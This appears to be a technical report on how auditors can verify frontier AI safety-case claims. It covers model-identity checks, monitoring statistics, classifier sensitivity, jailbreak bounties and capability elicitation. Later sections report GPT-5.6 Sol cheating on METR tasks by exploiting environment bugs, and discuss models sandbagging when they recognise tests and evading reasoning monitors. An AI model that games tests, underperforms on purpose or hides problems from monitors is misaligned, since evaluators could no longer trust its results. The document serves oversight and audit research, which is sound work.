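One way to reduce the overhead is to commit to every computation and prove only a random sample. Another is to use a weaker proof. The method in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* takes milliseconds because it checks only the values along a path through the network. However, the proof is about 3.4 megabytes and discloses some of the weights, which a frontier developer may not accept.

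### Comparing outputs

The last method treats the service as a closed box and looks for a statistical signature in its answers. It can catch a substitution that the developer conceals in its own reports. It is hard because outputs can also change when the model has not been substituted, for example after a change in temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks each token.

Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, tested a method that allows for this. The auditor needs a copy of the claimed model and 200 answers from the service, each to a different prompt. The auditor's software then runs the answers through the copy and calculates how surprising each one is:

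*z* = Σ(*s* − *H*) / √(Σσ²)

Here *s* is the surprise of a token, which is high when the model gave that token a low probability. *H* is the expected surprise at that point under the model, σ² is the variance, and the sums run over all tokens in the answer. If the claimed model wrote the answer, *z* should usually be near 0.

The software picks the temperature that brings the total of the 200 scores closest to zero, which removes most of the effect of legitimate settings. It then counts the answers that still score above 3. Mei and colleagues set the limit on this count by generating answers from the claimed model under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations. With the open model Qwen3.8-27B and short answers, for example, the audit raises an alarm if more than 7 of the 200 answers score above 3.

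The method had a false-alarm rate of at most 6.9% on each of 26 honest services, which ran either Qwen3.8-27B or Gemma-4-31B-it. In 13 of 16 settings, it caught at least 69% of simulated services that sent 10% of their requests to another model. The table gives the detection rates for models substituted for Qwen3.8-27B.

| Substitute for 10% of requests | Short answers (up to 30 tokens) | Longer answers (up to 400 tokens) |
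|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, another family | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash, a smaller relative | 83% | 99% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release, from an outside provider | 33% | 69% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, from its developer's platform | 42% | 0% |

The last row is the most worrying for an auditor, because a frontier service that goes wrong may well fall back on its previous release, and the method is worst at detecting that substitute. With longer answers, detection never rose above 7%, even when Mei and colleagues doubled the number of requests or raised the substituted share to 25%.

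Prompt changes were easier to detect. For a service known to add its own system prompt, the method raised an alarm in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% of audits with longer ones. It mostly missed heavy quantization when answers were short.

Each audit cost less than $0.16 in fees and took two to eight minutes on one GPU. False alarms limit how often an auditor can run the test. At a false-alarm rate of 6.9%, a weekly test would produce three or four false alarms a year, and an hourly test more than one a day. Mei and colleagues work at TokenRhythm Technologies, a company, and their paper is a preprint, so the results need independent confirmation. They report that two earlier tests detected none of the 10% substitutions on short answers, but the team had adapted both tests to its own setup.

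The test in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) needs full access to a reference model, so for a frontier model the scoring would have to run inside the developer's clean room or an enclave. The paper adds that test prompts should look like ordinary traffic, because a dishonest provider could send only suspicious-looking prompts to the assessed model.

Chauvin and colleagues compare a service's outputs with its own earlier ones, so they don't need a copy of the model. They look for prompts on which two tokens are almost tied as the most likely output. At the lowest temperature, the model sometimes gives one and sometimes the other. Even a tiny change to the model can break the tie, after which the same token appears every time. To find such prompts, they send each random input three times and keep those that get different replies. This took fewer than 1,500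 requests for most commercial services. They tested the method on 131 endpoints and report that it costs a thirtieth as much as comparable methods.

This method detects a change but doesn't identify the model, so the auditor has to establish by other means which model is running on the first day. It also doesn't show whether a change is a new model or a harmless software update.

### Choosing between the methods

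| Method | A pass is evidence that | The auditor must trust | Cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed hashes | Each machine loaded the listed files | The software on the serving machines | Minutes per load | A dishonest machine can report the expected hash |
| Attestation | An enclave ran approved software on a model with the right hash | The hardware vendor and enclave design | About 48 times a GPU in the prototype; perhaps 5 times with GPU enclaves | Unattested machines; flaws in the enclave |
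| Zero-knowledge proof | One answer came from the committed weights | The cryptography and the code that implements it | Often minutes per answer, even for small models | Impractical at frontier scale on current peer-reviewed results |
| Output comparison | The answers are consistent with the claimed model | The reference copy, and that the service treats test traffic normally | Cents and a few GPU-minutes per test | Close relatives of the model can pass |

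Signed hashes need little enough computation to use on every machine, and output comparison is a good second check because it doesn't rely on the machines' own reports. Attestation would strengthen the hashes wherever the hardware supports it. Zero-knowledge proofs would give the strongest evidence about a single answer, but an auditor shouldn't plan a frontier audit around them yet.

### Many variants on thousands of machines

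Suppose the developer in the example runs the service on 4,000 machines. The service uses three versions of the weights (one of them quantized), four system prompts for different products, two classifier versions and five sets of tools. These make 120 possible configurations, so claim 1 can no longer refer to a single fingerprint.

The auditor should first ask for a list of the configurations in use, with a signed manifest for each. If there are 12, claim 1 becomes the claim that every machine runs one of those 12, and the gateway should log which one served each session. If the evaluators don't have time to test them all, they should test claim 5 on the most capable combination, with the full-precision weights, the widest set of tools and the longest reasoning time. For claim 3, they should test the configuration whose classifier is likely to miss the most. The safety case must then include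 an argument that the results also hold for the untested configurations.

Checking hashes requires no sampling, since software can compare 4,000 reports every hour. The auditor also needs to know which running copy sent each report. Otsuka and colleagues describe SPIFFE, a system that checks a program's properties and then issues it a short-lived certificate. It can do this for thousands of copies without anyone registering them by hand, but it authenticates the container a program runs in and doesn't guarantee what the program will do.

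Sampling is useful for slower checks, such as having an engineer inspect what a machine has loaded. If 40 of the 4,000 machines run the wrong model, a random sample of 299 has about a 95% chance of including at least one of them. If only one does, the chance of including it is 7.5%. The developer should give the auditor its list of machines before the auditor draws the sample, and the auditor should compare the list with the cloud provider's bill.

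A random sample of sessions can miss rare configurations. If one configuration handles 0.5% of traffic, a sample of 299 sessions has a 22% chance of containing none of its sessions. The auditor should therefore sample each configuration separately. The test by Mei and colleagues would then need 200 requests for each of the 12 configurations, or 2,400 in all. With a 5% false-alarm rate per test, the chance of at least one false alarm across the 12 tests would be 46%, so an alarm should lead to a retest before anyone suspends the claim.

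Outside requests also have to reach the right machines. The auditor can't choose where the service sends an ordinary session, so it should use test accounts across different regions, products and price plans, and run some tests at busy hours. The developer could direct a session to a chosen machine to check that machine, but this would reveal the test. Only sessions that look ordinary can test the routing.

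## What a clean monitoring record supports

Suppose the logs in the hypothetical case are complete and the right model is in service. In the first month, the developer finds no confirmed misuse in 10 million sessions. Misuse is confirmed when a reviewer concludes that a user got help with a cyberattack. The developer cites this record to support its safeguard claims (claims 2 to 4). The strength of this evidence depends mainly on how likely the developer was to notice misuse if it occurred.

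### The rule of three

Assume at first that the developer notices every case. Let *p* be the chance that any one session involves misuse. The formula for finding gaps in a log by sampling also applies here. If sessions are independent, *n* of them contain no misuse with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, which falls to 5% when:

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

If monitoring finds no cases in *n* sessions, the rule of three gives 3/*n* as the upper limit on the rate per session, with 95% confidence. At 10 million sessions a month, that limit is an average of three cases a month. At any higher rate, a clean month would happen less than 5% of the time.

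Drug safety specialists use the same rule for side effects that never appeared in a trial. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that regulatory guidance advises against estimating how common a side effect is from reports that people happen to send in. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* says that reviewers who see zero events should ask how thorough the detection methods were, how many patients took part, and for how long. The simple rule of three doesn't account for how thorough the detection was.

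To include it, let *s* be the detector's sensitivity, the chance that the developer confirms a case of misuse when one occurs. A session now produces a confirmed case with probability *s* × *p*, so the limit becomes:

*p* ≈ 3/(*s* × *n*)

In the example, suppose the classifier flags 80% of sessions in which a user gets help with an attack, and reviewers recognise 75% of those. Then *s* is 0.8 × 0.75, or 0.6, and a clean month is compatible with up to about five cases. The classifier's 80% is well below the 98% that claim 3 requires on planted requests, because a user who got help has already evaded the block. If attackers adopt new methods that lower the true value of *s* to 0.05, the same record is compatible with up to about 60 cases a month.

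The upper limits on these monthly totals do not depend on traffic. A service with 100 million sessions has a smaller upper limit on the rate of misuse per session, but the limit on the number of cases is still 3/*s*. The auditor can reduce the limit on cases only with a better detector or a longer clean record, and a longer period gives attackers more time to find methods that the detector misses. Five cases a month might be tolerable for spam, but not for attacks on industrial control systems.

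Sessions missing from the log don't count towards *n*. *Missing data as data* similarly notes that a report of no burglaries is stronger evidence when it comes from 99% of a city's population than when it comes from 10%.

### Measuring the detector's sensitivity

The auditor can't estimate *s* from the monitoring record, because a month with no confirmed cases looks the same whether the detector missed none or 50. As with claim 3, the auditor has to plant realistic misuse sessions and count how many the developer confirms. The flagged sessions should go into the reviewers' normal queue, because *s* also depends on how many of them the reviewers confirm.

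This estimate has a margin of error. If the developer confirms 60 of 100 planted sessions, the true sensitivity could plausibly be between about 0.5 and 0.7. A cautious auditor would use 0.5, which raises the limit from five cases a month to six.

The same statistics determine how many planted requests the auditor needs to support the 2% miss rate in claim 3. If none gets through, 149 requests are enough for 95% confidence. If one gets through, the auditor needs 236, and if two do, 313. A classifier with a true miss rate of 1% meets the claim but would pass the 149-request test only 22% of the time. The auditor can combine several weeks of tests to get a larger sample if the classifier and its settings haven't changed.

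The mix of planted requests also affects the result. *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026) tested a detector for prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material a model reads. The detector caught 86% of the malicious records in their original form, 97% of the transformed ones, and almost all of the synthetic ones. Its overall score of 95% was a weighted average, so a larger share of synthetic records would have raised it even if the detector were no better. The auditor should ask for a separate *s* for each type of attack.

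For some types, *s* may be zero. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) examined a classifier that sorts security incidents into fixed categories. The classifier identified none of the incidents that belonged outside those categories, whereas a frontier model identified about half. The paper concludes that no correction for sensitivity can recover a class that the classifier never predicts. When *s* is zero, the formula gives no upper limit.

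### Why attackers break the formula

The formula treats 60 cases of misuse as 60 separate chances of detection, but an attacker who finds a method that works will use it again and may share it. Suppose the detector catches 60% of attack methods every time and the rest never. If all 60 cases in a month use the same method, the chance of a clean record is 40%, whereas if the cases were independent, it would be 0.4^60, which is practically zero.

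Attackers also try different methods, dropping those that get them blocked and keeping those that work, so the methods still in use tend to have a low *s*. The auditor should therefore count both the sessions and the attack methods that the detector has faced, because even a million harmless conversations do not test whether it can recognise a new attack.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that in one test of the model without production safeguards, the attacker gets *n* attempts, and the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. In the hypothetical case, if the classifier misses 2% of harmful requests and attempts are independent, an attacker with 50 attempts has a 64% chance of at least one success. An attacker who learns from each refusal would do better. Claim 4 allows reviewers 24 hours to act on a flagged case, which is enough time for 50 attempts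 unless the service suspends accounts automatically.

### Published figures for deployed classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a safeguard that Anthropic built for Claude Sonnet 4.5 against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A probe that needs little compute monitors the model's internal activity during every exchange and passes suspicious exchanges, about 5.5% of traffic, to a classifier that needs more. In December 2025 the team ran the system in the background on real traffic, where it flagged 0.05% of queries for refusal. A rate this low means the system would refuse few ordinary queries, but it does not show what share of harmful requests the system catches, since a classifier that missed every harmful request could have the same flag rate.

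To test sensitivity, the team offered bounties for a single method that could extract detailed answers to eight forbidden questions. Over an estimated 1,736 hours and 198,000 attempts, participants found one high-risk vulnerability. The team defined this as an attack that answered more than five of the questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model. The previous generation of classifiers had 13 such vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts.

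The new rate is about a quarter of the old one, but it's based on a single event. At the old rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, with a 12% chance of one or none. That calculation assumes independent attempts, so the real uncertainty is greater. The result also depends on who is attacking. Bounty participants found no universal jailbreak (a method that works across many forbidden requests) that got an intermediate version to answer all eight questions in such detail. Cunningham and colleagues report that experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for that version, using automated tools and substantial effort.

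OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gives a more direct estimate of *s* for a deployed misuse monitor. A fast classifier picks out conversations about biology or cybersecurity, and a second model decides whether to block them. On deliberately difficult test cases, the system caught 94.8% of the biological ones and 80.6% of the cyber ones. Specialists checked the cases, which came from real traffic, OpenAI's own investigations and synthetic examples.

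If the monitor's sensitivity were 80.6% for every cyberattack, a clean month would be compatible with up to about 3.7 cases. But the test used real conversations that OpenAI had already noticed and synthetic ones that cover only attacks somebody thought of. The card also gives no false-positive rate for this test, and a monitor can catch more harmful requests by flagging more requests overall.

The UK's AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks for cyber requests in every round of its tests, often within hours. Its testers could read the monitor's reasoning and see its decisions immediately, which real attackers can't do. OpenAI worked to fix the reported jailbreaks before launch, but the institute expects further testing to find similar ones. Against an attacker who has such a jailbreak, *s* could be far below 0.806.

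OpenAI reports an outside test of GPT-6 Astra that measured both kinds of error. SecureBio found that the safeguards refused 82.9% of the biology requests they should refuse and allowed 95.3% of benign ones. The figures for GPT-5.6 Sol were 66.2% and 99%, so the increase in correct refusals came with almost five times as many refusals of benign requests. The test also counts refusals by the model itself, so the figures don't isolate the classifier's performance.

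### The cost of checking every day

Frequent checks find problems sooner, but they also produce more false alarms. Suppose a daily test has a 5% false-alarm rate and the safeguard never changes. The chance of no alarms in 30 independent tests is 0.95^30, or 21%, so the auditor would get at least one false alarm in 79% of 30-day months.

Testing many categories at once also makes false alarms more likely. OpenAI compared the predicted rates of several kinds of disallowed content from GPT-5.6 Sol and its predecessor, using a 10% significance level without correcting for multiple comparisons. With ten independent categories and no real differences, that approach would produce at least one false alarm about 65% of the time. It's reasonable for finding changes to investigate, but it raises too many false alarms to be used for suspending a safety claim automatically.

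The simplest remedy is to make each test stricter by dividing its 5% false-alarm rate by 30. This keeps the chance of any false alarm in a month to at most 5%, but makes each test less likely to detect a modest decline. A cumulative-sum chart avoids much of this loss of sensitivity by adding up small signs of trouble over several days.

Suppose the auditor plants 100 varied harmful requests a day. At the permitted miss rate of 2%, about two get through. The auditor wants to know if the miss rate rises to 5%, and updates a running total each day:

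new total = max(0, old total + today's misses − 3.3)

The allowance of 3.3 is between the two misses expected at a 2% miss rate and the five expected at 5%, so the total tends to stay near zero while the classifier works as claimed and to climb if the miss rate reaches 5%. If the planted requests are independent, setting the alarm at 6.3 causes at most one false alarm a year on average. In this invented week, the classifier gets worse on day 4.

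| Day | Misses out of 100 | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 5 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 6 | 4.4 |
| 6 | 4 | 5.1 |
| 7 | 6 | 7.8: alarm |

A separate daily test with an alarm at five misses would have caught the change on day 4, but it would also raise a false alarm on about 5% of days. To keep false alarms below one a year, the auditor would have to set the alarm at eight misses, which no day this week reached. The chart also helps the auditor find the cause. Its total was last at zero on day 3, so any change to the classifier around then deserves attention.

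A sequential test suits a single decision, such as whether to renew a certificate. After each batch, the auditor calculates how many times more likely all the results so far are under a 5% miss rate than under a 2% rate. If the auditor raises an alarm only when this ratio is at least 20, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%, however often the auditor checks.

### When the users change

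An alarm may mean that the users have changed while the safeguard has stayed the same. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that Anthropic's earlier classifiers wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in one general benchmark and 26% of those in a much harder one. An influx of professional chemists could therefore raise the flag rate sharply even if nobody was misusing the model.

In the hypothetical case, suppose the classifier flags 0.1% of ordinary sessions and 5% of sessions with security professionals. If professionals' share of sessions grows from 1% to 3%, flags rise from 14,900 to 24,700 a month. Reviewers may then miss the 24-hour limit in claim 4, even though the classifier works as before.

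The reverse is more dangerous. Suppose 40 successful attackers a month switch from a method that the classifier flags 60% of the time to one that it flags 5% of the time. The classifier then flags 2 of these cases a month instead of 24. Among 14,900 flags, a drop of 22 is only 0.15%, far too small to notice on a dashboard.

Sensitivity can also fall when legitimate uses change. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that probes trained on short inputs to detect requests for help with cyberattacks worked poorly on long ones. If users start to submit whole codebases, attackers can do the same, and the classifier may miss more of their requests even if its settings stay the same. Gomez and colleagues also expect assurance about classifiers to weaken faster than assurance about logging or access controls, because attack techniques keep changing.

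The auditor can separate these effects by tracking indicators for each group of users and each type and length of request. A fixed set of planted requests helps show whether the classifier has changed, because the requests stay the same when the users change. The auditor also needs a second set that is updated to include current attacks, since a classifier can keep its score on old attacks while missing new ones.

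### When the number decides a release

A developer that needs a clean record to release its next model has a reason to make the record look clean. Car makers faced a similar incentive with emissions tests. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of installing software in diesel cars that detected official tests and turned on the full pollution controls only during them, and Volkswagen admitted using it. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University had helped expose the problem by measuring exhaust on the road with portable equipment.

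An AI developer could similarly apply a stricter classifier to accounts that it suspects belong to the auditor. A team under pressure to report zero confirmed misuse could use less blatant methods, such as narrowing the definition of "confirmed" or giving reviewers less time for each case. Either change would make the record look better by lowering *s*. Test questions can also end up in a classifier's training data, perhaps by accident.

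Brundage and colleagues recommend protecting audit criteria against gaming and letting auditors define their own metrics instead of only validating the company's choices. One way to guard against gaming is to keep some tests hidden. In part of its testing of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI took half the attack prompts from an automated attacker it hadn't used to produce training data. An outside auditor should go further and choose its own attacker. The auditor also has to replace its planted requests regularly, because the developer's logs will contain all of them.

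The auditor could also rotate the indicators without announcing the order, so that the developer can't concentrate on one number. For example, the auditor might measure the classifier's miss rate one month and have a second reviewer repeat the decisions on closed cases the next. But a cumulative-sum chart needs an unbroken series, so the auditor should measure a few indicators every month and rotate the others.

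After the month has ended, the auditor can also choose which real sessions to examine. A random sample is useful for checking reviewers' decisions on flagged cases, but it's a poor way to find misuse the classifier missed. If 60 of 10 million sessions involve misuse, a random sample of 1,000 has about a 0.6% chance of including even one. Sessions that scored just below the flagging threshold are a better place to look, though they won't include attacks that the classifier scores as harmless.

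## What monitoring cannot show about a model's capabilities

Claim 5 in the hypothetical safety case is that, without safeguards, the model cannot complete a named attack task. Suppose the developer offers as evidence that it knows of nobody who completed the attack in a month of 10 million sessions. This is weak evidence for claim 5, and it becomes weaker as the safeguards improve.

### Why one success outweighs millions of quiet sessions

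A single confirmed success refutes claim 5, however many other sessions were uneventful. The auditor first has to rule out a false alarm, since the user may have done the hard part or attacked a toy system. The success is confirmed once a specialist has reproduced the attack with the model doing the hard part.

Uneventful sessions do little to support claim 5 because hardly anyone in them attempts the attack. Suppose 50 users each make one serious attempt in a month and, if the claim is false, the model would succeed in one in ten of the attempts that reach it. The classifier misses 2% of harmful requests, so on average one of the 50 attempts reaches the model. The developer confirms 60% of actual misuse. The expected number of confirmed successes that month is therefore 50 × 0.02 × 0.1 × 0.6, or 0.06.

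A clean month is thus about 94% likely if claim 5 is false, and certain if it is true. An auditor who initially saw a 30% chance that the claim was false should lower that to about 29%. If the classifier blocked every attempt, the record would contain no evidence about claim 5. The auditor can't use the rule of three here because nobody knows how many serious attempts there were.

### Is very wide use a search in itself?

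The developer could reply that if the model could carry out the attack, one of its users should have come across it by now. Those users act as an enormous test team. They bring problems, tools and ideas that no evaluator would think of, and some are security professionals.

This argument holds for tasks that many people want done and that the safeguards allow. If thousands of programmers had tried for months to get the model to do a certain kind of repair and all had failed, that would be evidence of a limit. The closest case for claim 5 would be vetted security firms that use the model with looser safeguards to test their clients' defences. Their failures would be much stronger evidence than the lack of reports from the general public.

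But wide use spreads tokens over many problems, and hardly any single problem gets more than a tiny share. If the average session uses 20,000 tokens, the example service processes 200 billion tokens a month, as many as 4,000 test runs of 50 million tokens each. According to *More compute, more capability*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), models solved about 8% of AISI's narrow cyber tasks only when they had 10 million tokens or more. No model completed The Last Ones, a simulated attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, with a budget under 30 million tokens, which is as many as 1,500 average sessions use.

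Many short attempts don't make up for the lack of a long one. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) compared one long attempt with several shorter ones that used the same total number of tokens. Splitting the tokens helped most with questions that a model answers directly and least with tasks such as repairing software, where the model works in an environment that changes as it acts, as it would in a network attack.

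A successful attack may also leave no trace that the developer can recognise. A user can take partial answers from the model and finish the attack on another computer, so the log contains only what looks like ordinary help with code. Monitoring is worthwhile because wide use can reveal dangerous capabilities that the evaluators missed, but it can't replace a determined attempt to elicit them.

### Elicitation and how much it matters

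The evidence for claim 5 has to come from people who try hard to make the model succeed. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sets out an inability argument about cyberattacks. The developer picks a way the model could cause harm, such as helping a technical non-expert find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure. It then picks proxy tasks, which are concrete exercises that stand for this ability, usually capture-the-flag challenges in which the solver has to find a string hidden in a target system. If the model scores below a set threshold, the developer concludes that it can't raise the non-expert to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice.

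The conclusion fails if the evaluators didn't bring out the model's full capabilities. To do this, they can improve the prompts, add tools such as a web browser, build a harness that lets the model plan and retry, and train the model further on examples. Under the strictest standard that Goemans and colleagues describe, evaluators stop only when more effort brings little improvement and no known technique would predictably bring much more. Less effort is enough if the attacker is unskilled. A state may be able to train a model on private collections of vulnerabilities that evaluators can't match, so Goemans and colleagues recommend a threshold low enough to leave a margin.

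One developer's framework also says elicitation should match the resources of the relevant attackers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave it 75% on this point but called for more detail on the resources it assumes those attackers have.

McFadyen and colleagues measured the effect of the number of tokens a model may use per attempt. They ran six models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks. Each model attempted every task ten times, five of them with feedback from the software on whether its answers were right. The model could submit up to 999 answers per attempt, and the software summarized earlier work when the model's context filled up.

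| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (percentage points, except HealthBench) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
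| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 on the benchmark's own scale |

The gains varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath set had only 12 tasks. The gains in software engineering were small partly because the usual budgets are already generous. McFadyen and colleagues deliberately kept their techniques simple, so the results are a lower bound on what a determined team could achieve.

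Performance on cyber tasks improved strongly with larger token budgets. On a set of 71 tasks, all ten models that AISI tested were still improving at the limit of 50 million tokens. AISI also estimates how long a cyber task can be, in human working time, for the best models to complete it 80% of the time. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased this estimate from about 2 hours to 14.

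This extra capability is cheap. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that runs limited to 50 million tokens cost around $10 on average and less than $60 at most. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (2025) found that less than $36 of computing could improve a cyber agent's performance by more than 40%. In those tests, repeatedly refining the prompt worked better than repeating the same attempt, so a test that only repeats attempts understates what an attacker could do.

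To tell whether a budget is large enough, McFadyen and colleagues calculate how fast the score is still rising at the limit:

slope = (score at the limit − score at half the limit) / log₁₀ 2

They treat a slope below 1 percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens as weak remaining growth. Suppose the model in the example solves 40% of easier versions of the attack task with 25 million tokens and 43% with 50 million. The slope is 3 / log₁₀(2), or about 10 percentage points per tenfold increase, so the evaluators should raise the token budget before they treat a zero on the full task as the model's limit.

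The number of attempts also limits what a test can show. If the model fails 60 times out of 60, the rule of three puts its success rate below 5%. An attacker who makes 50 attempts, at a cost of about $500, could still have a 92% chance of at least one success. Showing that this chance is no more than about 5% would take 3,000 attempts without a success, at a cost of about $30,000. With a poor harness, even 3,000 attempts would only give a more precise estimate of how the model performs with that harness.

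*Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a claim about a model's capabilities is a claim about a testing configuration if it leaves out how the evaluators elicited them. Claim 5 should therefore specify the tools, the harnesses, the token budget and the number of attempts. This makes it narrower than "the model cannot do this", but an auditor can check it. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) also includes a checklist item on whether the developer has looked for evidence against its claim. The auditor could ask whether anyone on the evaluation team stood to gain from making the model succeed.

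### The same weights in a different harness

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games in which the model has to work out the rules and goals itself. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, published two scores for GPT-6 Astra on the same day in September 2026. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives 62.7% with the Standard harness, which carries forward only the notes the model chooses to write. It gives 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, which also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories.

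These are the best scores for each harness, and they came at different levels of reasoning effort. With both at the highest effort, the scores were 62.7% and 98.6%. At low effort they were 17.5% and 98.0%, so an evaluator who used only the Standard harness at that level would have missed most of what the model could do. The higher score also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

ARC Prize keeps the Standard harness because it allows a fair comparison between companies' models. But an inability claim depends on the highest score anyone can get from the model, so a test for claim 5 should use whatever harness suits the model best.

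OpenAI had already raised the issue in July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the two settings raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. The official harness had discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages when the history grew long. OpenAI has a commercial interest in this result because it sells the interface it recommends instead, but ARC Prize's own results for Astra are consistent with it.

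Puzzle games are very different from cyberattacks, and the harness usually has a smaller effect on other tasks. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, tested five models with three harnesses on general office-assistant tasks such as searching the web and reading files. Changing the harness moved Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy on the harder tasks by up to 28 percentage points, but GPT-5.5's by only 6. Starace had predicted that more capable models would depend less on the harness, but the results did not support this. A harness with separate planning, acting and reviewing roles helped the Claude models on the harder tasks but not the models from Google and OpenAI. Evaluators therefore have to try several harnesses on each model. The study was done by one independent researcher, and the simplest harness had a different set of tools from the other two, which may explain part of the gap.

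An auditor's main difficulty is that the developer doesn't control the harness. Customers who use the model through an API write their own. Someone could publish a better harness next month and make claim 5 false, even though every serving machine still reports the right model hash and the developer's settings haven't changed.

### Problems with the tests themselves

METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. METR (2026) tried to measure it for GPT-5.6 Sol, but the model cheated more often than any public model that METR had tested with the same harness. It exploited bugs in the test environment or used strategies that the task ruled out. The result depends almost entirely on how METR scores those attempts:

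| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

METR considers none of these figures robust. It still judged that the model's software and research abilities were not far beyond the state of the art. That judgement is reasonable, but it relied on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores from OpenAI, the model's developer.

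Counting cheating as failure avoids overstating what a model can do, but it can understate it, which is the dangerous error when a safety case claims that the model is unable to do something. A model that breaks into the scoring system instead of the target has failed the task but shown some skill at breaking into systems. If 600 of the 3,000 attempts used to test claim 5 involved cheating, the auditor should treat them as unresolved and have the evaluators repeat them in a repaired environment.

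Tests can also be too easy to show where a model begins to fail. AISI's narrow cyber tasks take a human up to 12 hours, and in May 2026 AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded on the longest of them almost every time. These results give only a lower bound on what the models can do. Once a model solves all of a developer's proxy tasks, the developer has to find harder ones or give up the inability claim.

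A failure can be just as hard to interpret. In AISI's first evaluation of Mythos Preview, the model didn't complete Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on operational technology, such as the systems that run industrial equipment. It got stuck in the part that involves ordinary computer networks, so AISI warned that the result didn't necessarily show the model was weak at attacking industrial systems. McFadyen and colleagues note that a newer version later completed both of AISI's simulated attacks, including this one. For claim 5, evaluators should also start the model at later stages of the attack, since a real attacker might get past an early obstacle by other means.

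Evaluators often have too little time for this work. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that SecureBio had four business days to test GPT-6 Astra before its release, although an independent evaluation often needs at least 20, according to a voluntary standard for evaluators. SecureBio therefore narrowed its assessment.

### When a model recognises a test

Models may behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested. A model could deliberately underperform, leading evaluators to conclude wrongly that it lacks a capability. In 2024, Goemans and colleagues thought the models of the time were very unlikely to be capable of such deception. Two years later, METR observed "substantial situational awareness" in GPT-5.6 Sol, which reasoned about the test environment as it worked.

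Evaluators have often read a model's written reasoning to find out whether it was trying, but this check is becoming less reliable. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that problems are harder to detect by reading GPT-6 Astra's reasoning than by reading GPT-5.6 Sol's. The finding comes largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade its monitors, and OpenAI also found that Astra breaks safety and security restrictions less often overall. These results show no sign that Astra deliberately fails real capability tests, but the auditor should no longer accept a transcript that looks sincere as proof that the model did its best.

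Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* separates two questions that an evaluation may have to answer. The first is how much a human adversary could get out of the model by modifying it or building tools around it. The second is what the model might do if something in real use unlocked behaviour it hadn't shown in the test. Claim 5 mostly concerns human attackers, so strong elicitation covers most of it. If the developer also wants to use that result to argue that the model couldn't carry out the attack of its own accord, a low test score isn't enough, because the developer has to answer the second question too.

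### What continuous records can contribute

Continuous records can show that an evaluation took place as the developer described it. The evaluation software should log every planned attempt with its model hash, safeguards, tools, harness, tokens used and outcome. The auditor can then check that the safeguards were off and that attempts with a limit of 50 million tokens didn't stop at 5 million because of a timeout. Attested test runs would make these entries harder to fake. The auditor should also compare the log with the computing bill. If the log lists 3,000 attempts but the bill would cover 4,000, the 1,000 unlogged attempts might include a success.

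The log has to include attempts that crashed. Starace planned 6,255 runs and completed 5,907. The 28-point gap for Claude Opus 4.7 excludes runs affected by a software fault. If those runs are counted as wrong answers, the gap shrinks to 14 points, because the fault mostly affected the harnesses in which the model did best. For claim 5, counting crashes as failed attacks would make the developer's safety case look stronger than it is, and the auditor can detect this only from a record of each run.

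Monitoring can also raise an alert when the model does something that the evaluators thought it couldn't. This works best with partial progress, which is far more common than a complete attack. The Last Ones, for example, has 32 steps, and AISI counts how many a model completes. Suppose the attack in claim 5 has ten steps and the model never got past step 4 in the evaluation. The evaluators can describe step 5 to the developer's reviewers and ask them to report any session that contains it. A specialist then has the model try again from the same point without the user's contributions, because the user may have pasted in a finished step and asked for an explanation.

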